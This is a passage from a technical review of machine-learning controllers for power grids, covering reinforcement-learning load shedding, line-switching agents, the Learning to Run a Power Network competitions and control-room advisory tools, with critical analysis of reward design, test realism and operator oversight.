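Voltages are fractions of their normal value. ΔVᵢ is the voltage at bus i minus a lower limit when the voltage is below that limit, and zero otherwise, so the controller gains nothing by pushing voltage above the limit. The limit is 0.7 for the first 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 0.8 until 0.5 seconds, 0.9 until 1.5 seconds, and 0.95 from then on. ΔPⱼ is the load cut at bus j in that step, as a fraction of a reference power, usually 100 MW. The last term, u, penalises invalid actions, such as cutting load at a bus that has none left.

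One second after the fault clears, a bus voltage of 0.85 per unit is 0.05 below its limit and incurs a penalty of 13 points per 0.1-second step. With a 100 MW reference, cutting 20 MW incurs a single penalty of 30 points, so the cut is worthwhile if it ends the shortfall at least three steps sooner. The researchers chose the weights partly by trial and error, keeping the combination that performed best in training. The weight of 150 on load shedding is therefore a tuning parameter and does not measure what losing power costs customers.

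The controller is a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each of the eight actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. In training, it starts by acting at random and does so less often as its estimates improve. Training took 1.2 million decisions and 21 hours, and included short circuits at three buses.

### Tests against relays and model-predictive control

The researchers compared the controller with fixed relays and with model-predictive control. At each step, model-predictive control uses an explicit model of the grid to calculate which sequence of cuts should work best over the coming seconds. It makes the first cut, then takes new measurements and calculates again.

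Of 960 test scenarios, 462 required load shedding. The learned controller earned a higher reward than the relays in 92% of these. It beat model-predictive control in only 57% of cases when the latter had an exact model of the air conditioners, but in 91% when the researchers changed two properties of the motors by 10% without updating that model. The learned controller had also trained on the old values, so it seems less sensitive to this particular error, though real grids can differ from their simulators in many more ways.

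The two methods differed more in speed. For an eight-second event, the learned controller needed 0.13 seconds of computing on average, and model-predictive control needed 23.73 seconds. Model-predictive control therefore took about three times as long as the emergency itself, too long for its plan to be of use.

A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean that fewer customers lost power. In one scenario the paper describes in detail, the relays scored about −3,779 and the learned controller about −1,272. The learned controller shed 120 MW less load at one bus and about 15 MW less at another. With a 100 MW reference, those reductions account for only about 200 points of the 2,507-point difference. Most of the rest came from faster voltage recovery.

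Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, moved to a 300-bus grid, where the controller could shed any amount up to 20% of the load at each of 46 buses in every step. They also switched to a training method that makes random changes to the neural network's parameters, tests each change in simulated faults, and moves the parameters in the directions that scored best. Hundreds of processors can run these tests at once, which cut training from about 40 days to less than 10 hours.

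This controller beat the relays in 99% of 170 test faults and performed about as well as model-predictive control. A controller trained with a widely used alternative algorithm failed to restore voltage in 3 of the 170 faults, while the relays failed to do so in more than half.

The relays' settings probably explain part of that failure rate. Their last stage acts only if voltage stays below 0.90 for 1.5 seconds, but the test requires voltage to return to 0.95. If voltage settles at 0.92, the relays cut no more load and the run fails the test. Engineers could raise the threshold to 0.95, although the relays would then cut more load in some cases. A comparison with relays tuned for the same requirement would show more clearly how much learning adds.

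In a larger test on a synthetic Texas grid, the controller shed 26% less load on average than the relays (Huang, 2023, *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*).

| | 39-bus grid | 300-bus grid | Synthetic Texas grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses where the controller can cut load | 3 | 46 | 258 |
| Test cases | 462 needing load shedding | 170 | 56,000 |
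| Cases with a higher reward than relays | 92% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Computing time, learned controller | 0.13 s | 0.72 s | |
| Computing time, model-predictive control | 23.73 s | 63.31 s | |

### The claim of 20 to 65% fewer customers

PNNL's *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019) reports that the 39-bus controller can reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% and shorten recovery by 16% on average "in a test environment". The news article cites the 2019 paper, but neither the range nor the average appears in that paper, which measures rewards and megawatts rather than customers.

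The closest figure is from the scenario described above, in which the relays disconnected 60% of the load at one bus and the learned controller disconnected none. The 60% is a share of that bus's original load, not a reduction in the total load cut. The 26% average on the Texas grid is a better guide because it covers 56,000 scenarios and measures load directly, but it compares the controller with only one set of relay settings on a synthetic grid.

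Huang and colleagues also describe the software as decision support for operators, which is hard to reconcile with their tests. The simulated controller acts every tenth of a second, and voltage has to recover to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. They suggest that the software computes actions quickly enough for operators to verify them when necessary. Operators could do so in a slow overload cascade, but not in the seconds after a short circuit.

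### HADREC

PNNL continued the work in the HADREC project, funded by ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. The project's partners were Google, PacifiCorp, which is one of the largest grid operators in the western United States, and the software company V&R Energy. PNNL's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021) said the technology would react 60 times faster and be ready for integration with a production system by the end of 2022. PNNL also planned to license it to utilities.

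The team first had to deal with changing grid conditions, which also caused problems for the stability models described earlier. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a controller on many grid conditions, together with a short numerical description of each. When conditions change, the software searches only for a new description and leaves the neural network unchanged. According to Huang, this takes about 5 minutes on the 300-bus grid, compared with 11.6 hours for the original training. That is fast enough to follow changes in demand over a day, but too slow to adapt during a fast cascade.

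The team also built a hybrid that switches between the learned controller and rule-based control. They tested it first on the Texas grid, then on a model of a real grid with about 20,000 buses. PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots from its control system.

PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the project's final report, gives as its main results for the PacifiCorp system a response about 20% faster than current industrial practice and a 70% improvement in "tripped generator output". The second figure measures generator disconnection rather than load shedding, and it comes from a single case in which generators were about to lose synchronism. Conventional protection disconnected eight of them, with a combined output of 1 GW, while HADREC disconnected one, with an output of 300 MW. Keeping the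 other generation online may have spared customers indirectly, since it would otherwise have needed replacing.

The 20% improvement is also far smaller than the 60-fold improvement announced in 2021, probably because the two figures use different baselines. The 20% improvement is over automatic equipment that was already fast. The final report says the technology can shorten emergency action "from minutes to seconds", which fits a 60-fold improvement over operators working through written procedures.

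By the end of the project, the team had connected the software to V&R Energy's monitoring tool, tested it with recorded data from PacifiCorp's control system, and released the code publicly. The final report lists no patent applications or follow-on funding, and the only licences it mentions are for open-source tools. It describes no trial in which HADREC controlled PacifiCorp's grid.

Disconnecting real customers to test a controller would be hard to justify, but engineers have tested other new controllers on live grids. Sandia National Laboratories' *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* describes tests on the western North American grid of a controller that damps oscillations by adjusting the power on a direct-current link, which doesn't disconnect anyone. A learned load-shedding controller could at least run alongside the relays without being able to act, so that engineers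 could compare its outputs with the relays' actions.

Staff acceptance may be another obstacle. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that control room staff are traditionally hesitant about new automation and need to be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctions. If a controller acts ten times a second, staff could switch it off in advance but could not realistically intervene between two load cuts. Vu, Mukherjee and Yin (2022), of PNNL, acknowledge that learned control usually cannot guarantee the grid's safety, and they propose a training method that makes safe voltage recovery more likely.

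### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have added better inputs, more goals and tolerance for delays, but several have gone back to the 39-bus grid. Two of them deal with frequency.

*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency* (2026) trains a controller to both stabilise frequency and limit voltage changes. In simulated emergencies on a 60 Hz grid, frequency never fell below 59.58 Hz and returned to 59.91 Hz within 40 seconds. Voltage deviated by at most 6.7% after the fault. The controller cut significantly less load than an earlier learned controller, a stronger baseline than fixed relays.

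The controller also worked with communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. This matters because PNNL's computing times don't include the time needed to collect measurements and send commands. At the 0.5 Hz per second of the earlier example, frequency would fall by 0.4 Hz during a 0.8-second delay. The controller also worked for fault locations that were not in its training data, and with demand between 90% and 110% of the training level. Demand on a real grid varies by much more than that between a mild night and a hot afternoon.

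*Deep reinforcement learning adaptive under frequency load shedding* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, using a learned controller to supplement the fixed relays, which remain in service as a last resort. On a modified 39-bus grid, this combination kept frequency stable with less load shedding and required little computation. If the learned controller does nothing, the relays still act at their usual thresholds. But they can't undo an unnecessary cut by the controller, so the arrangement protects better against missed emergencies than against false alarms.

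*Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Voltage Control* gives a voltage controller the layout of the grid as well as its measurements. A graph network processes both, and a second network decides how much load to cut at each bus. The reward weighs the cost of load shedding against voltage stability. The researchers again tested the method on a simulated 39-bus grid. In principle, knowing the layout should help the controller adapt when a line goes out of service, which is when the controller is most likely to be needed. Graph networks have had mixed results in stability prediction, so this ability to adapt probably needs testing on many different layouts.

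Some of the computing can be done before an emergency. *Causality aware LLM enhanced graph representation learning* (2026) cuts the time needed to calculate emergency controls from more than 35 minutes to 39 seconds, which is fast enough to prepare a response to a possible fault and update it every few minutes. Its neural network gives an answer in less than 30 milliseconds.

Another way to save time is to avoid a central computer. *Machine learning for scalable and optimal load shedding* trains a separate neural network for each load centre. Each network learns from local measurements alone to reproduce the cut that a full optimisation would choose for that location. This makes the response less dependent on communication links, which may fail in the same storm or attack that damaged the grid. The disadvantage is that two faults can look alike locally but require different cuts.

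A learned model can also help before an emergency. On islands with little inertia, losing a single generating unit may trigger load shedding. *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025) estimates how much load shedding would be needed and includes that estimate when scheduling power plants. Operators can check such a schedule hours ahead, and relays still disconnect the load.

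### Who loses power

The 2019 reward penalizes every megawatt of shed load equally, whether it supplies a hospital, a factory or an empty office. In the detailed scenario, nearly 90% of the load the controller saved relative to the relays was at one bus. The reward only adds up the cuts, so it does not favor spreading the savings across buses.

Geography can make this unfairness persistent. Suppose voltage in a city recovers if the controller cuts either 60 MW in district A or 120 MW in district B, because A is closer to the weak part of the grid. A controller that minimises total megawatts will choose A every time. Alternating between the districts would share the outages but raise the average cut to 90 MW. Limiting the cut in A to 40 MW would also share them. That cut provides two-thirds of the relief, and cutting 40 MW in B provides the rest, for a total of 80 MW per emergency, 20 MW more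 than cutting only A.

Sharing outages among districts requires much less additional load shedding when the problem is frequency, because a megawatt cut in one district helps almost as much as a megawatt cut in another. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* points out that demand also changes with voltage, which affects how well each cut works. Still, a utility can usually rotate the districts it disconnects without cutting much more load. Fixed relays don't rotate districts by themselves either, so customers in the first block lose power every time frequency reaches the first threshold, until engineers reassign the blocks.

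A learned controller could choose different districts each time, but it would need a record of which districts lost power before. PNNL's 2019 controller receives only the last second of measurements and is trained on single emergencies, so it cannot learn to rotate outages over a year. One solution is to include each district's past outages in the controller's inputs and penalize further cuts to districts that have already lost power more heavily. A simpler one is for people to update the list of districts available for load shedding after each event, so that the controller decides only how much load to cut in those districts.

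A larger penalty for disconnecting critical users is not enough to protect them. With the 2019 weights, the controller loses 1.5 points for each MW it cuts. If engineers make that penalty ten times as large for a district with a hospital, the controller loses 300 points for cutting 20 MW there, but it loses 1,000 for a single step with unrecovered voltage. It would still disconnect the hospital if this were the only way to avoid the voltage penalty. To prevent this, engineers have to remove the district from the controller's possible actions. Other districts then take more of the cuts, and if the protected area is large, they may not have enough load to cut to save the grid.

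Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A machine learning-based load shedding method for improving resilience of power system*, criticise traditional methods for neglecting priorities among loads. They combine a model that predicts frequency with a learned controller that accounts for these priorities. Utilities and regulators still have to set the priorities in advance, because software cannot settle whether a water pumping station comes before a care home, or how many extra megawatts are worth cutting to spare a district that lost power last month.

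Some customers can reduce their demand without losing power altogether. In a test described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), grid companies sent a computing cluster a surprise emergency signal modelled on a real loss of generation. The cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds, slowing or delaying low-priority jobs first. In other tests it cut 40% within about a minute, and held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. Unlike the load-shedding results, these come from real equipment.

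A 135 MW data centre that cut its demand by 30% could provide the 40 MW reduction needed in the earlier three-line example without any district having to lose power, provided the overloaded lines held for 40 seconds. A frequency cascade would usually be too fast for this to work.

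## Learned control of line switching

Load shedding cuts off some customers, whereas line switching can sometimes relieve an overload without disconnecting anyone. An operator reroutes power by opening or closing a line, or by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation. This costs almost nothing because the breakers work by remote control, whereas changing the output of power stations means paying their owners. But opening the wrong line can start a cascade. Researchers have trained controllers, called agents, to choose which switching actions to take. All the results below come from simulations.

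### Why opening a line can help or harm

Power divides among all the routes between generators and customers, with more flowing on routes that have less reactance, so operators can't send it down a particular line. When the difference in voltage angle between the buses at a line's two ends is small, the flow on the line is roughly that difference divided by the line's reactance. A calculation based on this approximation, called a DC power flow, is fast because its equations are linear, but it leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power.

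Suppose a power station at A supplies 150 MW to a city at D by two routes, one through B and one through C. A fifth line connects B and C. Each line can carry up to 80 MW. Lines A–C and B–D have twice the reactance of the other three.

| Line | Flow with all lines closed | Flow with B–C open | Flow with A–C open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 90 MW | 75 MW | 150 MW |
| A–C | 60 MW | 75 MW | 0 |
| B–D | 60 MW | 75 MW | 75 MW |
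| C–D | 90 MW | 75 MW | 75 MW |
| B–C | 30 MW | 0 | 75 MW |

With all five lines closed, A–B and C–D are about 13% overloaded. Line B–C causes this by giving power a way around the two high-reactance lines. Opening B–C splits the power evenly between the two routes, so no line carries more than 75 MW. Opening A–C instead forces all 150 MW through A–B, which is then 88% above its limit. A–B would soon trip and black out the city.

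Opening B–C is the right choice, but it gives only temporary relief. Losing any of the other four lines would then push the full 150 MW onto one route, so the operator would still have to start a plant near the city or reduce the city's demand.

### Choosing a line after each round of outages

The controller that Zhou and colleagues trained makes a choice like this after every generation of outages. They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe sequential decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The state is the status and loading of every line, and the action is to open one line or do nothing. The next state depends on a power-flow calculation and on which overloaded lines happen to trip, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state.

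The reward for each generation is zero or negative. If the cascade continues, it is

R = −1 − 100·(1 − e^(−0.01·N)) − D − α·a − 100·f

N is the number of new line outages and D is the share of the remaining demand lost. The value of a is 1 if the agent opened a line and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the power-flow calculation has no solution. The penalty α must stay below 0.995, the penalty for one outage, so that opening a line on purpose is always penalized less than losing one.

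On a five-bus grid with eight lines, the researchers could find the best policy exactly. They kept generation and demand fixed, so the state was just which lines were open or closed, giving at most 256 states. Starting with two lines out, a program tried an action and followed the cascade to its end, then backtracked until it had tried every possibility. It then improved the policy step by step until no change raised the expected reward. Without intervention, the two outages spread across the grid, but the best policy stopped the cascade by opening one more line.

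This exhaustive approach is impractical on the 118-bus grid, whose 186 lines have about 10⁵⁶ possible patterns, before counting differences in loading, so a neural network has to estimate which action is best. Such networks normally begin training with random values, which here would mean opening lines at random. Zhou and colleagues argue that training should instead start from a policy of always doing nothing, which is equivalent to a cascade without any control, and improve on it. They first collected a wide range of grid states by taking random actions in the simulator, labelled every state "do nothing", and trained the network to reproduce the labels. They left the other actions a small probability, because an agent that never opens a line can't learn when doing so helps. They also blocked the agent from trying to open lines that were already out. With these changes, the agent learned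 faster than with the standard method.

As the first section described, the trained agent clearly reduced line outages on the 118-bus grid but reduced lost load only slightly. This is because the formula subtracts 0.995 points for each line outage but only 1 point for blacking out every remaining customer in a generation, unless the calculation also fails. An agent trained this way can therefore score higher by blacking out every remaining customer than by losing two lines. A utility would have to give lost load more weight before using such an agent.

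The agent's most frequent action was to do nothing. When it did open a line, it repeatedly chose from the same small group, which suggests that a utility could concentrate monitoring and automatic devices on those lines. The researchers also recommend checking each proposed action with a fast simulation before carrying it out.

### When switching is worse than doing nothing

In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained six agents on grids of 39, 57 and 118 buses. For each grid they simulated 500 cascades, each starting with two random line outages, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. After every line failure, the agent could open one line or do nothing.

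The agents use three learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward of each action. The other two, A2C and PPO, raise the probability of actions that turn out better than a second network predicted, and PPO also limits how much one update can change those probabilities. Each method has a plain version and a graph version that combines each line's data with data from lines up to two connections away.

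The table shows the average number of lines lost per test cascade, including any that the controller opened itself.

| | 39 buses | 57 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the grid | 46 | 80 | 186 |
| No action | 19.2 | 26.3 | 102.3 |
| Random switching | 24.0 | 33.2 | 128.9 |
| Heuristic | 25.6 | 33.1 | 152.8 |
| Weakest learned agent | 18.9 | 25.9 | 115.8 |
| Best learned agent (graph PPO) | 16.2 | 20.9 | 87.4 |

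With the best agent, the three grids lost 15.7%, 20.5% and 14.5% fewer lines than with no action. They also lost 27.8%, 24.5% and 4.8% less load.

On every grid, the two simple strategies did worse than no action. On the 39-bus grid, the average cascade took out 19.2 lines with no action, 24.0 with random switching and 25.6 with the heuristic. Part of the increase comes from counting the lines that the strategy itself opens. But customers also lost more load, about 20% more on each grid with random switching and 5%, 78% and 24% more with the heuristic.

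After every failure, the heuristic opens a new line, choosing the one whose loss would shift the least power onto others. As described, it has no option to do nothing. The random strategy does, but only as one of dozens of choices. These comparisons therefore show that constant switching does harm. A stronger test would compare the learned agents with a simple rule that opens a line only when a power-flow calculation predicts an improvement.

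Training did not reliably prevent the same mistake. On the 118-bus grid, five of the six agents lost more lines than were lost with no action, and three of those five also lost more load. Any of them could have matched the no-action result by never switching a line. This is a good reason to start training from a do-nothing policy, as Zhou and colleagues did, although nobody has tested that approach on these agents.

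The small reduction in lost load on the largest grid needs a different explanation from the one in the earlier study. In Sami and colleagues' reward, losing all demand carries the same penalty as losing every line in the grid. Losing one of the 186 lines is therefore penalized as much as losing about 0.5% of demand, which gives load nearly 200 times as much weight relative to a line as in Zhou and colleagues' reward. (As printed, the formula would reward lost load, but the text describes a penalty and the results fit the text, so this is probably a typing error.) The researchers suggest that the trade-off between saving lines and saving load is harder to manage on larger grids. There may also have been little left to save, since even with the best agent, the average cascade took out 87 lines and broke the grid into 40 pieces.

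### How closely these cascades resemble real ones

In Sami and colleagues' 118-bus tests, even the mildest cascade destroyed 97 of the 186 lines if nothing was done to stop it. On real grids, most outages stop after one or two lines. The agents never faced an outage that would have ended harmlessly, so the tests can't show whether they would leave one alone. Zhou and colleagues included harmless outages because an operator doesn't know in advance which outages will spread. Sami and colleagues chose the first two outages at random, while Zhou and colleagues favoured groups of two to four lines that meet at one bus, a pattern unusually common in utility records.

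Their simulator also trips only the most overloaded line at each step and lets the agent act after every trip, which gives it around a hundred chances to intervene on the largest grid. Generations of outages are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, and at that pace such a cascade would last most of a day or longer. Real cascades speed up and lose many lines together. The researchers justify the rule by assuming very short time steps, but the agent would then have to act automatically, because no operator could approve a hundred switching actions in quick succession.

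The simulator uses a DC power flow, so it does not model voltage, frequency or synchronism. An agent trained on it could choose a line whose switching balances the flows but causes a voltage collapse.

For these reasons, the 15% and 28% improvements are not reliable estimates of the gain on a real grid. The finding that poor switching is worse than none is more likely to hold, because a bad switching action on a real grid can also cause voltage and frequency problems.

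### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Relieving the first overload is easier than stopping a cascade once several lines are out. In 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition series on relieving that first overload. Entrants write an agent that keeps a simulated grid running for weeks at a time.

RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes its rules. By default, an agent can change one substation and one line per step, and must wait before changing the same one again. A line that stays overloaded too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects automatically. The run ends as soon as any customer loses supply, so an agent gets no credit for limiting the damage afterwards. The simulator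 calculates a full AC power flow, but it controls voltage and balances generation with demand itself.

Most of the possible actions are inside substations. Each substation has two busbars, conductors to which its lines, generators and customers connect. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation into two electrical nodes and changes the routes power can take. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) calculate that a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible arrangements. On their larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000.

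| Edition | What was new | How a winning agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, switching only | A network ranked actions, and the agent simulated the best few |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations | A graph network rated the layout that each change would produce |
| Summer 2020 | An opponent that disconnects lines | A network proposed actions, and simulation picked the safest |
| 2021 | Warnings to the operator | A network predicted line flows up to four actions ahead, followed by simulation |
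| 2022 | A 40% share of renewable energy | Tree search guided by a network |
| 2023 | Repeat of the 2022 task | A PPO agent, plus optimisation of power plant output |

These agents share much of their design. While every line is below a threshold, often 95% to 99% of its limit, the agent does nothing or gradually restores the standard layout. When a line exceeds the threshold, a neural network narrows thousands of possible actions to a few. The agent runs a power-flow calculation for each and chooses the action that most reduces the loading of the most heavily loaded line. If no switching action is enough, many agents change the output of power plants.

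The 2022 winner searched further ahead, using a method from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. The method simulates an action, then possible follow-up actions, and spends most of its time on the sequences that look promising. This can reveal that an action that helps now leaves no good options half an hour later.

*Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, a more recent entrant's account, describes a system that uses trained networks to shortlist 20 actions and then simulates them. It completed 150 of 208 week-long scenarios, failing in more than a quarter of them, and had an overall score of 61.33. It made 95% of its decisions within 0.06 seconds, and the slowest took 7 seconds. That is easily fast enough for five-minute steps and would leave time for a person to review the proposal.

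### What learning adds to search

Several strong entries used little or no learning. The agents in second and third place in 2022 used simulation, rules and optimisation instead of learning. The 2021 runner-up simulated 208 preselected actions and took the best one, using learning only to help decide when to send a warning.

van der Sar and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 14-bus grid. Their greedy agent simulates every allowed action whenever a line is close to overload, then takes the best. Without an opponent, it completed every four-week run, compared with 79% for a standard PPO agent. The greedy agent took 0.37 seconds per decision and the PPO agent took 0.002, so on this grid the main benefit of learning was speed that nobody needed. Speed matters more on larger grids, where simulating tens of thousands of actions could take longer than the five minutes available.

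When an opponent disconnected lines, neither agent finished any run. The greedy agent survived 9% of the time steps and the PPO agent 5%. The grid's small size may partly explain this, because with only 20 lines there may be no switching action that makes up for losing one.

Acting less often helped here as well. Without an opponent, a PPO agent that trained and ran with a threshold of 80% survived 45% of the time steps, while one with a threshold of 99% survived 97%. The researchers also tried a rule that opens a line when this would help. Once the agents were trained, the rule was used less than once in 200 runs without an opponent and about once in 100 with one, and it made little difference. Reconnecting lines that the opponent had opened helped much more. Opening lines, the only action available to the agents in the two cascade studies, was therefore almost irrelevant in this task, and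 most of the benefit came from changes inside substations. A cascade agent that could also rearrange substations might do considerably better.

Larger grids remain difficult for agents that learn without search. Marchesini and colleagues trained standard learning methods for 48 hours each. On the 14-bus grid, PPO survived 74% of a month on average, and 99% with an added rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no method survived more than 29% of a month, even with such rules.

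The latest work also suggests that search helps. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested AlphaZero-style agents on the 14-bus grid. The best version survived 98.4% of the time steps, compared with 91.8% for a carefully tuned PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. Its reward was 1 for each step that the grid stayed up and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. A more elaborate reward, which combined overloads, spare capacity, costs and distance from the standard layout, cut average survival from 7,937 of 8,064 steps to 4,484. In separate tests, agents that received only the line loadings learned faster than those that received all available measurements.

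Zetto and colleagues also removed the neural network's guidance from the search. The unguided version still reached 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for a guided one, and needed less training. They suggest that search and physics-based rules may contribute more to grid control than what the agent learns. The greedy agent's perfect record on a 14-bus grid supports this. Neither study shows whether it remains true on a grid with thousands of buses, where a search has to leave out most of the options and needs some way to choose which ones.

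Doing nothing is a poor strategy in this task because the competition grids overload regularly and an available action can usually fix the problem. It is a fairly good strategy in Sami and colleagues' cascades, where the grid is already failing and most switching actions make things worse. An agent therefore needs to distinguish between the two situations, but neither kind of test includes both.

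Grid2Op also simplifies real operation in ways that affect the results. Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, note that its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. It uses random attacks to represent N-1 security, while a real operator must check every possible loss. Real substations can't connect every line to every busbar, and engineers disagree about how often breakers can operate without excessive wear. *Power Grid Topology Control (2026)* describes the learned methods and the competitions as steady-state control, so they leave out the swings just after switching. An operator would also need a dynamic simulation before trusting an action on a stressed grid.

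### Warning the operator before failing

An operator who relies on an agent needs to know when it is about to fail, so the 2021 edition required agents to warn of failure in advance. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains the scoring. An agent could send a warning for one of three areas of the grid. The warning counted if it came 10 to 60 minutes before customers lost supply, and 35 minutes was ideal, because an operator needs time to study the problem but can't watch the grid all day.

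Each warning used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 a day. A run earned the full 100 points for warnings if it had no failure, or if it failed after a perfectly timed warning for the right area. The same warning for the wrong area earned about 67 points. A run that failed without a valid warning lost 200 points. Warnings made up 30% of the total score, and grid operating costs made up the rest.

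The winning agent scored 57.45 and the runner-up 47.63. The winner kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. In the other three, its last warning came ten minutes before the failure, too late to count. Marot and colleagues say that such late warnings often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. An agent can warn of a failure half an hour ahead, before the event that causes it, only if it checks beforehand which losses the grid could not survive.

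The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 days of its runs, and correctly warned of five failures. Many of the other warnings probably pointed to real trouble that the agent then resolved. But an operator who took over at every warning would have done so about ten times for every failure.

The organisers then tested how well simple rules could produce the warnings. Their first rule was to send a warning when one line was out and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acts, this rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. Adding a check of what would happen if the opponent disconnected another line raised this to 21. With an expert agent that actively manages the grid, the two rules gave valid warnings in only 10 and 13 scenarios. An active agent resolves many of the overloads that trigger warnings, so those warnings waste the attention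 budget. The failures that remain are the hardest to foresee, so a better agent may need a better warning system than a weak one does.

Marot and colleagues concluded that even the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, and they expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future. The system built on the 2023 competition still scored only 44.61 for its warnings, compared with 61.50 for operating the grid.

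One of the 2021 failures shows another difficulty with handing control back. The runner-up sent its last warning 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its standard layout, and customers lost power. An operator who stepped in near the end would have had little time to understand the unfamiliar layout before acting.

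## Advisory tools and the operators who use them

An operator using an advisory tool has to understand the situation well enough to judge the advice, often in the same few minutes the tool is meant to save. Some advisory tools already run in real control rooms, unlike the learned controllers for load shedding and line switching. But there is far more evidence about how operators work than about whether the tools make their decisions faster or better.

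### What an operator does when a line overloads

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Staff there run regional lines at 110 and 150 kilovolts. Each regular operator looks after one region and spends much of the day on planned maintenance. A senior operator sits among them and takes over the difficult overloads.

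Each desk has six screens, and a shared display covers one wall. Together they show live flows, alarms, forecasts, producers' plans, power prices, maintenance schedules and a rain radar. In quiet periods, operators move between these sources to test a theory about what is happening. For example, if prices are about to fall, producers may cut output and relieve a line without anyone intervening.

Koster saw operators stop exploring during an overload and concentrate on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only a bar chart of line loadings. He found that extra information got in their way. An advisory tool therefore has to be useful to operators who have stopped looking at most of their screens.

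In one case, the loading of a line or transformer rose to 110%. The operator held off but looked for nearby equipment that could relieve the overload if it got worse. The forecast showed no overload, so the operator began looking for a cause it had missed. At 120%, alarms confirmed the need to act. The operator worked out two ways to reroute the power and ran a contingency study on each, but neither solved the problem.

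The loads may have been less serious than these percentages sound. TenneT normally plans to use only half the physical capacity of duplicated equipment, so that one half can take over if the other fails. Koster notes that operators may temporarily accept 100% to 120% of this secure limit, which is 50% to 60% of physical capacity. If the readings referred to the secure limit, nothing was overheating yet. But at 120%, losing one of two parallel lines would have left the other 20% over its physical capacity.

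When switching isn't enough, operators ask a power station to reduce its output and wait for the company to reply. In an alert, the company can refuse, and TenneT may have to buy the reduction, but in an emergency operators can order it. During another overload that the forecast had missed, the senior operator isolated part of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily put the system at greater risk, and then searched several systems for the cause. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur.

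### From an alarm to an executed order

Advisory software can group and rank alarms, forecast the next overload, list a few remedies, and simulate each one before the operator sees it.

In the five-line grid from the previous section, lines A–B and C–D are 13% overloaded. An advisory tool would show the two alarms as one problem and estimate how long the overload will last. It would then recommend opening B–C and warn that the grid could not survive losing another line afterwards.

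The table lists the steps from this recommendation to the opening of the breaker. The durations are assumptions, chosen to fit the kind of steps Koster observed.

| Step | Without an adviser | With an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarms and identify the overload | 2 min | 1 min |
| Think of possible remedies | 4 min | A few seconds |
| Simulate them | 4 min | A few seconds |
| Read and question the recommendation | | 3 min |
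| Agree with colleagues and call staff at the substation | 3 min | 3 min |
| Send the command and check the new flows | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 14 min | About 8 min |

The phone call protects maintenance staff who may be working near the breaker. Faster software would hardly shorten the eight minutes, since human tasks take up nearly all of that time. If the operator distrusts the tool and spends four minutes repeating the simulation, the total rises to 12 minutes and most of the time saved is lost. This delay is realistic. Koster found that operators cross-check their systems' output before deciding, because they bear the responsibility.

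Generations of a slow cascade are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. Eight minutes fits within that interval, but 14 might not, so an adviser could make a difference early in a cascade but not in the final burst.

### TenneT's switching adviser

The best-documented control-room tool for advising on switching is TenneT's GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It recommends substation layouts for the next day. Operators check the next day's forecast in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for a result.

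The program first runs DC power flows for every permitted layout at each time step, with all equipment in service and then with each single piece out. It rules out layouts that open more than three busbar couplers (the switches that join a substation's busbars) and those in which one loss would cut off part of the network. From the rest, it keeps those that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.

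The program then joins these layouts into schedules. Each layout at each time step is a point on a graph, and each move to the next time step has a penalty that depends on line loading and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. Because the result depends on how much weight each goal receives, the program repeats the search with many randomly chosen weights.

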